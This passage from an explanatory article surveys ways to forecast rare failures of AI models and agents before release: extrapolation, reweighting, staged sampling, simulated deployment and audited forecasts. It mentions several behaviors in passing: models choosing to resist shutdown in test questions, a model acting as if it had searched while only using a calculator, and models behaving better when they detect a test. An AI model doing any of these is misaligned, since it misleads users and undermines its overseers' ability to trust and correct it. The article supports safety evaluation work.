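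A second test more closely resembled the decisions agents make. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, they were off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

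Neither test involved an agent that took several steps. One pass through the model gives the probability of a single fixed answer. An agent's outcome also depends on what its tools return, so researchers would have to run each task many times. Measuring a one-in-1,000 chance of failure on each of 1,000 tasks would take millions of runs. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and suggest studying shifts between the two in later work.

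### Making failures common, then reweighting

Another approach changes the model so that it fails often, then corrects for the change. This is importance sampling, which can also adapt old test results to new conditions. If the original model produces an output y with probability p(y) and the altered model does so with probability q(y), the failure rate of the original model is

μ = average over the altered model's outputs of F(y) · p(y)/q(y),

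where F(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model fails in 10% of runs, and each of these failures is 100,000 times as likely as under the original model. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. A thousand runs of the altered model would contain about 100 failures, while a thousand runs of the original would almost certainly contain none.

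In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by adjusting the original's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events in text generated by two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

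The estimate can be far too low if the altered model finds only some of the ways to fail. Suppose an agent can destroy a database by deleting it or by overwriting it, and both are equally likely. If the altered model only deletes, the estimate will be half the true rate, and nothing in the samples will show that the other half is missing.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to a model trained on children's stories to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. Like the experiments with GPT-2 Small, this involved text generated from a fixed prompt, not an agent with tools. As with importance weighting, an agent's long runs would make the weights very unequal. Altering the model also doesn't make rare tool faults more common.

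Testers can estimate how often a rare fault makes an agent fail by causing the fault themselves. If a truncated table occurs in one in 1,000 real runs, and the agent fails in 150 of 500 test runs with such a table, the fault causes failures in 0.03% of real runs. Finding 500 such runs by plain sampling would take about 500,000 attempts. Causing faults deliberately is practical for agents today, but the tester must have thought of the fault and know roughly how often it occurs.

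A third technique estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive responses. The method keeps the prompts that produce the longest responses, generates variations of them, and again keeps those with the longest responses. It then multiplies together the fractions of prompts kept at each stage. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the estimated probability of a response reaching the final length is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

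Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. The technique also needs a score that rises as failure approaches. Response length is one such score, but an agent that accepts half a table as complete may show no sign of approaching failure until it fails.

### Simulated deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real use instead of invented tests. Their method, developed at OpenAI, works as follows:

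1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use another model to count how many of these responses contain each type of misbehavior.

These rates are the forecasts. After release, the same grader measures the same types of misbehavior in conversations with the new model.

One advantage of the simulation is that the new model seldom identifies it as a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean result from a conventional test may not apply to real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

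In the main trial, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier models. When the real rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's existing tests of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

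Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some types of misbehavior are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9.

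The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

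Agents are harder to simulate because a run may include hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents at OpenAI. This second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

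A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra resources, the figure was only 11.6%. Of these methods, this one comes closest to handling long agent tasks, but a realistic simulation doesn't necessarily forecast failures accurately, and this test measured only realism.

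| Method | Trial on multi-step agents | Main weakness for rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | No | Assumes that tests and real use have the same distribution |
| Altered model with reweighting (Yang and colleagues) | No | Can miss some ways of failing |
| Staged sampling (Eshra and colleagues) | No | Needs a score that rises before the failure |
| Simulated deployment (Williams and colleagues) | Yes, mainly to test realism | Finds only failures that occur in the sampled runs |

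The last weakness is that a simulation can miss failures that are rare relative to its sample size, as the 3/n bound implies. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's responses, which is the bound for 100,000 responses with no failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

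### Test suites and real work

Even common failures can be hard to predict from a test suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

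OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents succeeded without help on 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI staff delegated to them. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

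A success rate on tasks of one length may not convert reliably into a time horizon. If success follows Hilton's curve, 1/(1 + t/h), a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks implies a time horizon of about two and a half hours. But Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On the same curve, a model with that horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks.

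Both figures could be right despite this gap, because METR chooses a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's staff decided which tasks to delegate. The mix of tasks could change the average a great deal. If an agent succeeds on 79% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, its average success rate is 52% when the two types are equally common and 38.5% when there are three hard tasks for each easy one.

The two figures also use different definitions of success. In METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks, a program scores each result against clear instructions. A delegated research task succeeds if the result is good enough for the work it belongs to, and code that passes its tests may still fall short of that. Real work also involves unclear requests, large shared codebases and goals that change along the way, so the suite may leave out many of the situations in which agents fail.

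### How reliable the time horizons are

Critics of METR's method mostly accept that time horizons are growing exponentially but question what the individual values mean. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models, which allow for this, predicted success on new tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, but some of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty.

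The human times are uncertain as well. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human attempts and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

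Estimates for the best models are the least certain because the earlier suite contained few very long tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update adds longer tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that, beyond the 30 hours the earlier suite covered, difficulty will keep rising at the same rate with the time a task takes humans. They also cite studies in which that time predicted AI success poorly, including one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of paid work.

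Even an accurate time horizon is of little use for estimating rare failures. It measures the length of tasks that a model fails half the time, and extrapolating from that to very high reliability requires assuming a shape for the success curve, which is disputed.

### The case for forecasting, and the case against

Those who think ordinary tests can predict rare failures argue that a model that almost never does something harmful still has a small, measurable tendency to do it. They expect this tendency to vary smoothly from one query to the next, with rare failures at its extreme end. Jones and colleagues found evidence for this in one kind of query.

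Simulated deployment can reveal failures that nobody thought of in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. Their forecasts remained informative with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, although the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

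Sceptics answer that the worst failures come from situations that no test contains. Suppose agent A has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on every task. Agent B fails only when a tool silently truncates a table, which happens in one run in 10,000, and then it always fails. The two have the same failure rate, and each has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 test runs without a failure. But if the tests contain no truncated tables, careful measurement would reveal A's small chance of failure on each task and find zero for B, so extrapolating from those tests would wrongly predict that B never fails.

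Simulated deployment could catch such faults if they already occurred under the previous model and the grader can recognize the resulting errors. A million recorded runs would include about 100 truncated tables, and a simulator that repeated the original tool results would present them to the new model. But a grader that sees only the truncated table probably can't recognize the error. Old records also can't contain faults in a tool that the previous model never had, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal risks created by a new model's abilities.

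The evidence so far supports forecasting failures that arise in familiar situations, where the remaining errors look like engineering problems, but it doesn't extend to new situations. Calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behavior, and the research on it covered only closely related chat models. For agents, q in the bound 3/n + q may matter more than anything a developer can measure before release.

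### Forecasts registered before release

The two sides make different predictions, so published forecasts could decide between them. Before releasing an agent, a developer would publish how many failures of each known type it expects per 100,000 runs, with a range, and the total rate it expects for serious failures of all other types. Comparing these forecasts with the failures seen after release would show whether the methods work at all for known types, and would test the sceptics' claim about the rest.

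Independent auditors would then measure the actual rates. User reports aren't enough, because nobody reports a wrong total that looks right. The auditors should check a random sample of runs, along with every reported incident, against the original records, using the forecast's definitions of failure. They should also compare each forecast with the assumption that the previous agent's rate will continue, which was hard to beat for GPT-5.4.

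If a developer forecasts one failure in 10,000 runs, 100,000 audited runs should contain about ten. Chance would usually give between 4 and 17, so 30 failures would contradict the forecast. For a forecast of one in 10 million, auditors would have to check 100 million runs to expect ten failures, but they could check fewer by pooling forecasts for different types of failure. If a developer forecast this rate for each of 100 types, 10 million runs should contain about 100 failures in total, and usually between 80 and 120.

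Releases that give an agent new tools or new kinds of work would be the most informative. If unlisted failures stayed within the forecast range in those releases, it would be hard to maintain that forecasts fail in unforeseen situations. If unlisted failures repeatedly exceeded that range while forecasts for known types remained accurate, the sceptics would be right about the part of the risk that matters most.

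Williams and colleagues have carried out parts of this test for chat. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misbehavior in real conversations, and their review found none. However, OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and checked the results itself. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues have published forecasts of GPT-5.5's rates of misbehavior in OpenAI's internal work. Outside auditors could compare these forecasts with the model's actual behavior in that work.
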